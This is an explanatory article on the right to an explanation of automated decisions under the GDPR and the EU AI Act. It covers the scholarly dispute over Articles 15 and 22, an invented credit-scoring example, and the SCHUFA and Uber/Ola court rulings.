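# The right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR and the EU AI Act, and what it means for clinical and public-policy models

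## The two laws and the terms needed to read them

In European Union law, the right to an explanation is a person's right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. Banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use such systems to score and sort people, who often learn little beyond the result. Two EU laws deal with this. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs what organisations may do with data about identifiable people. The AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. The right to an explanation appears in the title of an AI Act article, but lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contains such a right.

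### One refusal, several questions

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website and is refused within seconds. She writes to the bank to ask why. She is asking several questions at once, and the answers are in different provisions.

| What she wants to know | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Did a machine decide this? | GDPR Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) |
| How does the system work, and what can it do to me? | The same three provisions |
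| May a bank leave this to a machine? | GDPR Article 22(1), (2) and (4) |
| Can a person look at my case again? | GDPR Article 22(3) |
| Why did it refuse me in particular? | GDPR recital 71, which does not bind by itself, and Article 15(1)(h) as the EU's Court of Justice read it in 2025, in the Dun and Bradstreet case |
| If a loan officer decided, what part did the software play? | AI Act Article 86, for listed high-risk systems |

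She probably most wants to know why the system refused her in particular, but that is the question for which the legal wording is weakest.

### What each law regulates, and whom it binds

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It mainly binds the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. It protects the data subject, the person the data describes. The law applies regardless of the technology used, so a bank that refuses loans using a three-line spreadsheet rule falls under the same articles as one that uses a neural network.

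The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk posed by their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans to uses that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices, and the Commission's examples include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Commission wanted the law because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular decision or prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage, for instance in a hiring decision or a benefit application.

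Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or welfare office, uses the system under its own authority. The affected person is the person about whom the deployer makes a decision using the system's output.

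One organisation or person can hold several of these roles. If the bank buys scoring software and runs it on its customers, the bank is both controller and deployer, the software firm is the provider, and the applicant is both data subject and affected person. If the bank builds the software, it is also the provider.

The two laws overlap only partly. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) identifies two situations that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss. One is a system that uses only anonymised or aggregated data, even if the result seriously affects a particular person. The other, surely more common, is a procedure in which software does part of the work and an official makes the decision. In fraud detection, for example, an algorithm often picks out suspects for human investigators to examine. Article 86 of the AI Act can cover both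 situations, but only for certain high-risk uses and only where no other EU law already grants the explanation.

### The wording of the GDPR

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR each require the controller to tell the data subject if it uses automated decision-making, including profiling (automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person). The controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for that person.

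The three articles differ in when the controller must provide this information. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant herself, and the bank must inform her at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit agency. The bank must then inform her within a reasonable period of at most a month, or by the time it first contacts her or passes the data on, if that is sooner. Article 14 has exceptions, including for disproportionate effort and professional secrecy. Article 15 gives her a right of access on request, so she can use it after the refusal.

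In all three provisions, the duty applies "at least in those cases" where Article 22 covers the decision. This wording sets a minimum and leaves open whether a controller ever owes the same information about other kinds of automated processing.

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* has four paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her, or affects her in a similarly significant way.
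- Paragraph 2 lifts this in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.
- Paragraph 3 covers the contract and consent cases. The controller must offer safeguards, and at the least she can obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision.
- Paragraph 4 bars the decisions that paragraph 2 permits from resting on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The exceptions are explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and either way suitable safeguards must be in place.

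Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. That law must lay down its own "suitable measures" instead. So a benefit claimant whose case is decided by computer under such a law gets whatever safeguards it contains, while the loan applicant can rely on three in the GDPR itself. Paragraph 4 matters most to hospitals, because nearly all the data a clinical model uses is health data.

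Paragraph 1 is also ambiguous. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) observes that it can be read as a ban on such decisions or only as a right to object to them. On the second reading, a bank could automate these decisions freely until somebody objected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the stricter reading in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which treats such processing as permitted only in the three cases of paragraph 2.

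Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is the applicant's situation, as an example of what Article 22 is about. It repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds specific information for the person affected and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". It applies these safeguards to permitted automated decisions "in any case", which would include decisions that a statute authorises. No other part of the GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation.

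A recital helps interpret the articles but does not bind anyone by itself. Wachter and colleagues cite a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A court may therefore use recital 71 to work out what "suitable measures" means in Article 22(3), but an applicant cannot win a case on the recital alone.

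### Model, score, recommendation, decision

Article 22 turns on the word "decision", and people often use that word for three other things as well. A small invented example keeps them apart. Say the bank predicts whether a customer will fail to repay from two facts: *m*, the number of payments she has missed in the past two years, and *y*, the number of years she has spent in her current job. It estimates the probability of default as

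p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8*m* − 0.5*y*.

This formula, with its weights, is the model. The applicant has missed two payments and has been in her job for a year, so z is −1.9 and p, her score, is about 13%. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 10%, so the software displays "refuse", which is a recommendation. The decision is the act of refusing her the loan.

The 10% cutoff is not part of the formula. Someone at the bank chose it, perhaps because of profit margins rather than anything about her. Even a perfect account of the model would not explain why 13% led to a refusal.

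On the website, all four steps happen at once without human involvement, and Article 22(1) plainly applies. In a branch, a loan officer might see the recommendation and overrule it. If the officer really weighs the case, the decision is the officer's and Article 22 does not apply. That is much harder to argue if the officer clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day. It is also harder to tell whether Article 22 applies when separate companies carry out the steps, as when a credit agency computes the score and a bank acts on it. However, the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case of 2023 that a score can itself be the decision if it plays a determining role in what the bank does.

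### Why a system can be hard to understand

In 2016 Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity in machine learning. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) brought them into the debate about the GDPR.

Secrecy is the simplest. The bank's formula above is short, and anyone who remembers school mathematics could follow it, but if the bank keeps it secret, the applicant cannot know how it works. Disclosure would solve this. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets and software copyright when people ask for access to their data, but adds that these interests should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

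Lack of technical literacy is a different obstacle. Even if the bank published its source code, most of its customers would not understand it, because reading code is a specialist skill. They need somebody to explain it in plain language.

The model's complexity is the hardest to deal with. A model may combine hundreds of inputs through so many steps that even the engineers who built it cannot follow the path from a person's data to the result. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch", meaning that the system's process does not fit into terms a human mind can handle. Publishing such a model does not make it understandable. The organisation can choose a simpler model, or apply a second method to the finished complex model to produce an account of its output, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

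*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanations into a system can help with both illiteracy and complexity, but that secrecy is hard to remove and should sometimes remain. This seems right for illiteracy but less certain for complexity, because any account short enough for a person to follow must leave out most of what a very complex model does, possibly including the part that mattered.

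The obstacle to an explanation can be secrecy rather than the algorithm, so it helps to identify first which one applies. If an agency withholds a simple points table, advances in machine learning will not make it disclose the table.

### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

Wachter and colleagues distinguish explanations of "system functionality", which describe how a system works in general, from explanations of "specific decisions", which account for one result. They treat whether the person gets the explanation before or after the decision as a separate question.

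The example of the invented bank shows how the two distinctions combine. Before the woman applies, the bank can explain its system by telling her that it uses missed payments and time in the job to estimate the probability of default, and refuses a loan if that probability is high. After the refusal, it can repeat this and also explain the decision by telling her that her two missed payments put her at 13%, above the 10% limit, and that with one missed payment she would have scored about 6% and got the loan. The last part, which gives a change in her data that would have altered the result, is a counterfactual explanation.

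Information given before a decision can only describe the system, because there is no specific decision to explain yet. Wachter and colleagues make an exception for a simple model that the bank discloses in full, since a person can then work out her own result in advance, as the applicant could with the formula above. She can't do this with a complex model.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between global explanations, which cover a whole model, and local ones, which cover a single output. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, matches global explanations to the time before the decision and local ones to the time after. The match is convenient but inexact. A bank could answer a complaint about one credit refusal with a general leaflet on credit scoring, which would be a global explanation given after the decision and would not tell the customer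 why they were refused.

The GDPR's timing rules affect which kind of explanation is possible. The bank gives the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, so the notice can do little more than describe the system. An applicant can make an Article 15 request after the refusal, when both kinds of explanation are possible, and "the logic involved" could refer to either.

### Timeline

- 1978: France passes its law on computing, files and freedoms. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the final text. Under Article 2, no administrative or private decision that involves judging a person's behaviour may rest solely on an automated profile, and a court's decision may not rest on one at all. Article 3 lets people know and contest the information and the reasoning in automated processing whose results others use against them.
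- 1995: The EU adopts the Data Protection Directive on 24 October. The French government later told the Assemblée nationale that France had done much to inspire it. Article 15 of the directive limits solely automated decisions, and the only safeguard it names is the chance to put one's point of view, as Wachter and colleagues note. Article 22 of the GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest.
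- 2016: The European Parliament and the Council agree the GDPR in April, and it applies from May 2018. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points to the change in legal form: the directive had needed national laws to give it effect, while the GDPR became law in every member state directly.
- 2024: The AI Act enters into force on 1 August, with duties that start in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).
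- 2026: A regulation amending the AI Act enters into force on 27 July. It belongs to the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission had published on 19 November 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) recounts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among its effects the move of high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The package also includes a proposal to amend the GDPR, which the EU institutions are still negotiating.

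## The dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Scholars began to argue about a right to explanation within three months of the GDPR's adoption, and the Court of Justice did not answer the central question until the Dun and Bradstreet ruling of 2025. They were all interpreting the same few passages: the non-binding recital 71, the safeguards in Article 22(3), and the duty in Articles 13 to 15 to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, described a spectrum of views, from scholars who found only a limited right to information to those who thought that the provisions, read in context, do give a right to an explanation.

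### The claim of 2016

Goodman and Flaxman wrote for machine-learning researchers. They announced that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right by which a user could ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The legal argument took up only a few lines, and its basis changed between versions. As Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), point out, the first version relied on recital 71, while a later one dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14. The later argument comes to this:

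1. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.
2. Nobody can give such information without explaining how the model gets from its inputs to its predictions.
3. So people have a right to an explanation.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Goodman and Flaxman draw on computer science to support. They think an adequate explanation should at least show which features matter most to a prediction, or whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. But these are questions about the whole model, and a bank could answer both without looking at any one customer's file. The argument therefore supports less than the right described in the paper's abstract, which was a right to an explanation of the decision about the user.

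The claim spread anyway, and Wachter and colleagues list newspapers, a committee of the British parliament and Britain's data protection authority among those who repeated it. Companies had reason to pay attention, because the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### The denial of 2017

Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR gives people a binding right to have a particular decision explained after it has been made. They looked for this right in Article 22, in the notices under Articles 13 and 14, and in the right of access under Article 15. They did accept that people have what they called a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

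For Article 22, they reasoned as follows:

1. A recital can clear up an ambiguous article but cannot create a rule.
2. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision.
3. Article 22(3) is unambiguous about the minimum safeguards, and an explanation is not one of them.
4. So Article 22 does not give a right to an explanation.

They also argued that because authorities can fine controllers for breaching a duty, fairness requires the law to make that duty clear beforehand.

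The third premise is the weak one. Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures" and names three that a controller must "at least" provide. That minimum can be clear even if the general standard is vague. Wachter and colleagues concede that a future court could interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation. Their argument therefore shows that Article 22 does not explicitly include the right, but not that a court could never find it there.

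#### What the drafts show

The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR contained no right to explanation in what was then Article 20. As Brkan (2018) notes in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, the proposal did require controllers to tell people that automated processing existed and what effects they expected it to have. Lawmakers later moved that duty to Articles 13 and 14.

In November 2013 a committee of the European Parliament proposed much stronger wording. It would have barred profiling with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required safeguards including a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. The Council, which represents the national governments, left the explanation out of the article in its draft of December 2014 and put it in recital 58 instead. The final law follows the Council,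 and recital 58 became recital 71. Wachter and colleagues infer that the lawmakers deliberately made the right non-binding.

Selbst and Powles call this history inconclusive because the negotiators started from the 1995 directive and rejected many proposed additions, and failing to agree on an addition does not mean they agreed to exclude it. They also suggest that the lawmakers may have left the explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information. Brkan reads the recital as a compromise that left the final decision to the Court of Justice.

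The drafts show that the Parliament failed to get an explicit right to an explanation into Article 22. They are much weaker evidence of how lawmakers understood the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which appears in other articles.

Both sides also overlooked an oddity in the wording of Recital 71, which refers to an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". In the Parliament's draft, that assessment was plainly made by a human. Goodman and Flaxman inserted the word "algorithmic" in brackets when they quoted the recital in the first version of their paper, whereas Selbst and Powles inserted "human" when they quoted the Parliament's rejected text. If the recital kept the Parliament's meaning, it concerns an explanation of what the human reviewer decided, and making it binding would have given people less than either side assumed.

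#### Notices and access requests

The argument about Articles 13 and 14 is mostly about timing, since a notice given before the decision can only describe the system. Wachter and colleagues add that both articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, agree about Article 13 but find no such time limit in Article 14 or Article 15.

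Wachter and colleagues accept that people can use Article 15 after a decision, so they need other grounds for limiting it:

- Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which suggests the same meaning.
- "Envisaged consequences" looks to the future. The German text speaks of intended effects, which fits a description of what the controller plans to do.
- The 1995 directive already gave people "knowledge of the logic involved", and member states had mostly understood this as a general description.

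Before the GDPR, controllers in France and Britain had to name the factors behind a decision but could keep their exact weights secret. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA withhold its formula, weights and comparison groups. German law also gave people a separate right to an explanation of the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. Wachter and colleagues argue that this right would have been pointless if "the logic involved" had already covered those reasons. In Austria, however, the data protection commission once suggested that a controller might have to disclose both criteria and weights, depending on trade secrets.

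The separate German right is good evidence of how German lawmakers understood the directive, but weaker evidence about the GDPR, a later law with different wording. Selbst and Powles object that national readings of a repealed directive do not settle what the GDPR means. Wachter and colleagues themselves write that one cannot be certain from the wording alone.

#### The word "solely"

Wachter and colleagues argued that even if a right to explanation existed, it would seldom apply, because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Parliament tried to add "or predominantly" but failed, and Mendoza and Bygrave also conclude from this that "solely" is the only test. Wachter and colleagues suggest that even nominal human involvement may take a decision outside the article.

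That last step doesn't follow from the drafting history. Lawmakers can refuse to cover mostly automated decisions without exempting every decision a clerk signs unread. Bygrave argued in 2001 that a decision is still automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes final. Selbst and Powles add that the narrow reading would leave the provisions with almost no purpose.

The legal basis also affects who could use the right. A benefit claimant whose case is decided by computer under a statute could use a right derived from Article 15, but not one derived from Article 22(3). The reach of a right under Article 22(3) would also depend on whether Article 22(1) is a ban or only a right to object. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler were still trying to settle that question in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022).

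### The case for a right

Selbst and Powles thought that both earlier papers had neglected the most important word in the text. The directive had required "knowledge of the logic involved", while the GDPR requires "meaningful information" about it. Their argument runs:

1. The information must be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training.
2. It is meaningful if she can use it, for example to contest the decision or to work out whether she has a discrimination claim.
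3. A general description that leaves her unable to do either fails this test.
4. So Articles 13 to 15 require an explanation, whatever one calls it.

They did not want courts to prescribe a method of explanation. A rule that every explanation must list the principal factors, for instance, could exclude a neural network that its users could explain well in some other way. Like Wachter and colleagues, they also drew on translations. The French and Dutch texts use terms meaning "useful information", which fits a test based on use. It is hard to give translations much weight, because each side can find one that supports its reading.

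Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who has the applicant's data and a complete account of the model can work out her result. For example, applying the invented bank's formula to her data gives 13%.

This is right about a complete account, but neither side thought that the GDPR requires one. If the bank's leaflet says only that the bank considers missed payments and time in the job, it describes the system, but the applicant still cannot tell why she was over the limit. Selbst and Powles would answer that such a leaflet is not meaningful information. That may well be correct, but their argument would then depend mainly on the word "meaningful" and little on the model's predictability.

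They were also angry that the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper denies a right to explanation outright, although the text accepts a right to have the system's functionality explained. They predicted that the first company to defend a case on these provisions would cite the paper.

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé emphasize comprehension. They start from the premise that the people affected can't read many of these algorithms, and that with machine learning even the controller may not understand them. They proposed "legibility", a standard that combines transparency with comprehensibility, and read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 to support it. They think the controller should make clear both how the system is built and how it is used in practice.

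#### No contest without reasons

The argument from the right to contest needs less from the word "meaningful". Brkan makes it at length and credits Mendoza and Bygrave with it too:

1. Article 22(3) gives people a binding right to contest certain automated decisions.
2. A person cannot contest the substance of a decision without knowing what it was based on.
3. Courts should interpret a right so that people can actually use it.
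4. So the controller must give reasons.

The best objection to inferring a right to explanation from the right to contest a decision is that contesting may only require the controller to decide again, which nobody needs reasons to request. Wachter and colleagues had already seen this objection. Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998, for example, let people demand a new decision without learning anything about the old one. But Article 22(3) lists human intervention separately, and the right to contest would add very little to that if it only meant asking somebody to look at the decision again.

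Brkan supports the third premise with the Google Spain case, in which the Court of Justice derived what became known as the right to be forgotten from two provisions of the 1995 directive. She argues that the Court could similarly combine provisions of the GDPR, using recital 71 to resolve the ambiguity. Because Article 22(3) lists only minimum safeguards, adding another would not contradict it. If that argument fails, she argues that people should at least be able to find out why a decision based on sensitive data, such as health data, went against them, since the decision may be biased.

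Brkan wrote that the controller would ideally give the input data, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance and a reasonable explanation in words. Given the technical and legal obstacles, she expected that people would probably get only the explanation in words.

Mendoza and Bygrave connect giving reasons for a decision to fairness more broadly. Giving reasons can expose errors and bias, and it treats the person with respect. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2022) found scholars still divided over whether the GDPR requires explanations of individual decisions, and repeated the argument that the right to contest a decision supports requiring them.

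### What the regulators advised

The EU's national data protection authorities gave their own interpretation in guidelines known as WP251. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, published a draft in October 2017 and the final text in February 2018.

They rejected the narrow reading of "solely". According to the draft, which Selbst and Powles quote, human oversight counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the decision. They also accepted the main premise of Brkan's argument about the right to contest, that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made "and on what basis".

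But the draft also described Article 15 as a general form of oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision", which is very close to the position of Wachter and colleagues. Both sides could therefore quote the guidelines, and a controller would have had trouble working out from them what to tell an individual.

The draft guidelines gave clearer practical advice, under which a controller should normally tell people which categories of data it used, where the data came from, how it built any profile, why the profile is relevant and how it used the profile in the decision. The draft treated this information as generally more useful than a complex mathematical explanation, although experts might need the mathematics to check the system. The final guidelines ask controllers to find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, and do not require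 them to disclose the full algorithm.

The authorities also recommended that controllers audit their algorithms by testing machine-learning systems to prove that they work as intended and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results (quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, 2022).

In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), the American law professor Margot Kaminski argued that neither the guidelines nor the recitals are binding, but that both matter a good deal in practice, because courts use recitals to interpret the law and the authorities that write guidelines also enforce it. A company that ignores them therefore takes a considerable risk. This account of how regulation works is more realistic than a strict division between binding and non-binding text. It does not help much where the guidelines support both sides, as they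 did on explanations of individual decisions.

### How the arguments fared

In 2023 Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in the SCHUFA case, wrote that "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes the reasons for a certain result. AlgoSoc concluded in April 2024 that the balance had shifted in favour of a right to explanation in the GDPR. In 2025 the Court agreed, ruling in the Dun and Bradstreet case that Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to an explanation of how the controller actually used her data to reach a result.

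| Argument | What it rested on | What the Court did |
|---|---|---|
| A recital cannot create a right | Legal status of the text | Left this intact, since it based the right on Article 15 |
| Lawmakers kept the right out of Article 22 | Drafting history | Found a right in Article 15 regardless |
| Article 15 covers only the system in general | Wording and earlier national practice | Rejected it in 2025 |
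| Any human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 | The word "solely" | Weakened it in 2023: an automated score can be a decision if it plays a determining role |
| Information must be useful for exercising rights | Purpose, and the word "meaningful" | Accepted it in 2025 |
| Contesting a decision requires reasons | Purpose of Article 22(3) | Accepted it in 2025 as a ground for interpreting Article 15 |

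Wachter and colleagues had listed four ways in which a right to explanation might still come about. One was that a court would find it in Article 15, which they called plausible but unlikely. Their account of what the text left out has held up well, but they underestimated how readily the Court would interpret an unclear phrase in light of the rights it was meant to serve. Brkan had predicted this from the Court's earlier data protection cases.

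Loredan (2026) calls the ruling an unexpected resolution to the debate and writes that it "arguably confirmed" the right. "Arguably" seems fair, because the Court settled that people can get more than general information about the system, but how much more is still open to dispute. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) gives general readers an overview of the right in both the GDPR and the AI Act, which now grants one explicitly in Article 86.

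### Does such a right help?

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, developing a criticism they had first published in 2017, doubted both the legal basis and the value of the right. On the law, they called the combination of Article 22 and recital 71 a "strange mishmash" that could not firmly support a right to explanation, and they warned that its interpretation might differ from country to country. The ruling of 2025 has largely answered this objection. It has not answered their other one:

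1. An explanation right helps only people who ask for the explanation, understand it and act on it.
2. Most people lack the time or the expertise, and earlier privacy rights have already placed unreasonable burdens on them.
3. Many harms affect groups, and one person's explanation may not reveal them.
4. So the right can create an illusion of remedy, which Edwards and Veale call the "transparency fallacy", and draw attention away from more effective oversight.

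The invented bank illustrates the third premise. The applicant can learn that two missed payments put her at 13%, but she can't learn from this whether the bank wrongly refuses women more often than men. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of decisions, which an auditor with access to the bank's records could do in an afternoon. Edwards and Veale therefore wanted more attention paid to impact assessments, judicial review, public repositories of models, and agencies that could act on users' behalf.

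Kaminski answered that the GDPR provides for both. It gives individuals information and the right to contest decisions, requires impact assessments, and gives authorities powers to investigate. She argued for layers of transparency, with a plain account for the person affected and much deeper access for regulators and other experts. Norway's data protection authority had already described something like the deeper layer in a report on AI and privacy. SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, another version of Moerel and Storm's article, quotes the authority's position that an organisation must be able to explain and document its processing. If the authority suspects that an algorithm uses data unlawfully or leads to discrimination, it can ask the organisation to demonstrate how the system works.

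This answers the claim that explanation rights are insufficient, which Edwards and Veale had little need to argue because hardly any defender of the right thought it was enough. It does less to answer the claim that they distract. Whether companies that spend money on replying to individual requests spend less on audits is an empirical question that the legal texts cannot settle. Individual requests and audits may also support each other. An authority cannot inspect every system, so it depends partly on complaints to know where to look, and the 2025 ruling began with one person asking a company for an explanation. But when a system harms many people slightly, there may never be one who is willing to take a complaint that far.

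## The SCHUFA credit score: when a score counts as a decision

A woman known in the court papers as OQ took a complaint about SCHUFA to court. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness for its business partners. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to reveal which items it used or how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets, and added that its partners made the actual decisions.

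That last remark was also a legal defence. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA makes no automated decision and can argue that it owes no one "meaningful information about the logic involved".

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it can. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had generally assumed until then that Article 22 didn't apply to them if a human was involved at the last step.

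### How the Court reached its answer

The Court divided Article 22(1) into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly, because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it covers the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated.
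- **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that such a score affects the person significantly at the very least.

The Court applied the condition about automation to the scoring, which was plainly automated. It did not have to ask whether the lending was also automated, so the employee who refused the loan is irrelevant to this condition. The bank's actions matter only to the condition about effects. A score counts as a decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

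Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court says the score plays "a determining role". It treats this as equivalent to the lender drawing strongly on the score, but the two can differ. A bank could draw strongly on a score and just as strongly on the applicant's income, in which case neither alone would determine the result.

The Court supported its reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have made a decision, so it would not owe the applicant any information about the score's logic. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it. For example, if an agency had calculated the invented applicant's 13%, the bank could tell her about its own 10% limit, but only the agency would know how much each missed payment had added.

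This is a good argument for placing a duty on whoever holds the information, but a weaker one about what "decision" means, since a court could also have told banks to get the information from the agencies whose scores they buy. The Court's solution also, awkwardly, makes an agency's duties depend on how its customers behave. The same 13% is a decision when the agency sends it to a bank that always refuses above 10%, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs each case. The agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

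### A prohibition with three exceptions

The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, not only a right to object, so a breach can occur without anyone invoking it. It reasoned mainly from paragraph 2, which allows such decisions in only three cases, and also from the article's purpose of protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) adds a practical reason, which is that requiring people to find out about an automated decision and then object would most burden those least able to do so.

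SCHUFA therefore needs an exception for every score on which a lender draws strongly, whether or not anyone complains.

| Exception | Safeguards the person must have | Could SCHUFA rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | Human intervention, a chance to put her view, a right to contest | Doubtful, since its own contracts are with lenders |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | The same three, plus sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination | Only if German law authorises scoring and meets these standards |
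| The person has explicitly consented | Human intervention, a chance to put her view, a right to contest | Only if she really did consent |

The text of the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" for automated decisions that a law authorises. The Court used recital 71 to interpret that phrase and held that such a law must provide at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to challenge the decision. A benefit claimant whose case a computer decides under a statute can therefore expect the same three safeguards as a loan applicant. The Court's list leaves out the explanation that recital 71 also mentions.

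Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act regulates the use of credit scores but not their creation. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. If it is incompatible, SCHUFA has no legal basis for its scoring and automatically breaches the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions. The judgment did not order SCHUFA to give OQ the weights behind her score, but it rejected the argument that only the bank makes the decision.

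### When a reviewer's role is real

When one company both runs the software and employs the people who confirm its results, whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what those people do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this question on 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, in three cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In one of them, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said in its defence that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then examined each case under internal protocols, which required them to consider other facts as well. Both had to agree, according to the law firm De Clercq, and the district court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

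The appeal court did not, because it found too little evidence that the review, carried out at an office in Krakow, was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. There was also no sign that it had given three of the drivers a chance to respond. The remaining driver had been interviewed before Uber closed the account, and the court found real human involvement sufficiently plausible in that case.

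The outcomes of the three cases were as follows:

| Drivers | What they obtained | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers 1, 2 and 4, accounts closed | A finding that Uber breached Article 22, and information on the factors behind the decision and their weight at an aggregate level | Nothing on these two points |
| Uber driver 3, account closed after an interview | Nothing on these two points | Both the Article 22 claim and the request for information about automated decisions |
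| Six Uber drivers seeking data | Access to their data, and an explanation of how Uber uses it to set pay and allocate rides | A right to such explanations for decisions that are only partly automated |
| Three Ola drivers seeking data | Access to their data, and information on fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation | The same wider right |

In the last two rows, the court refused the requests because it applied Article 15(1)(h) only to decisions that Article 22 covers. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings. He points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated, and that people may need an explanation just as much when software plays a crucial supporting role. On the court's narrow reading, a company that adds a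 real reviewer also avoids having to explain its software under Article 15(1)(h).

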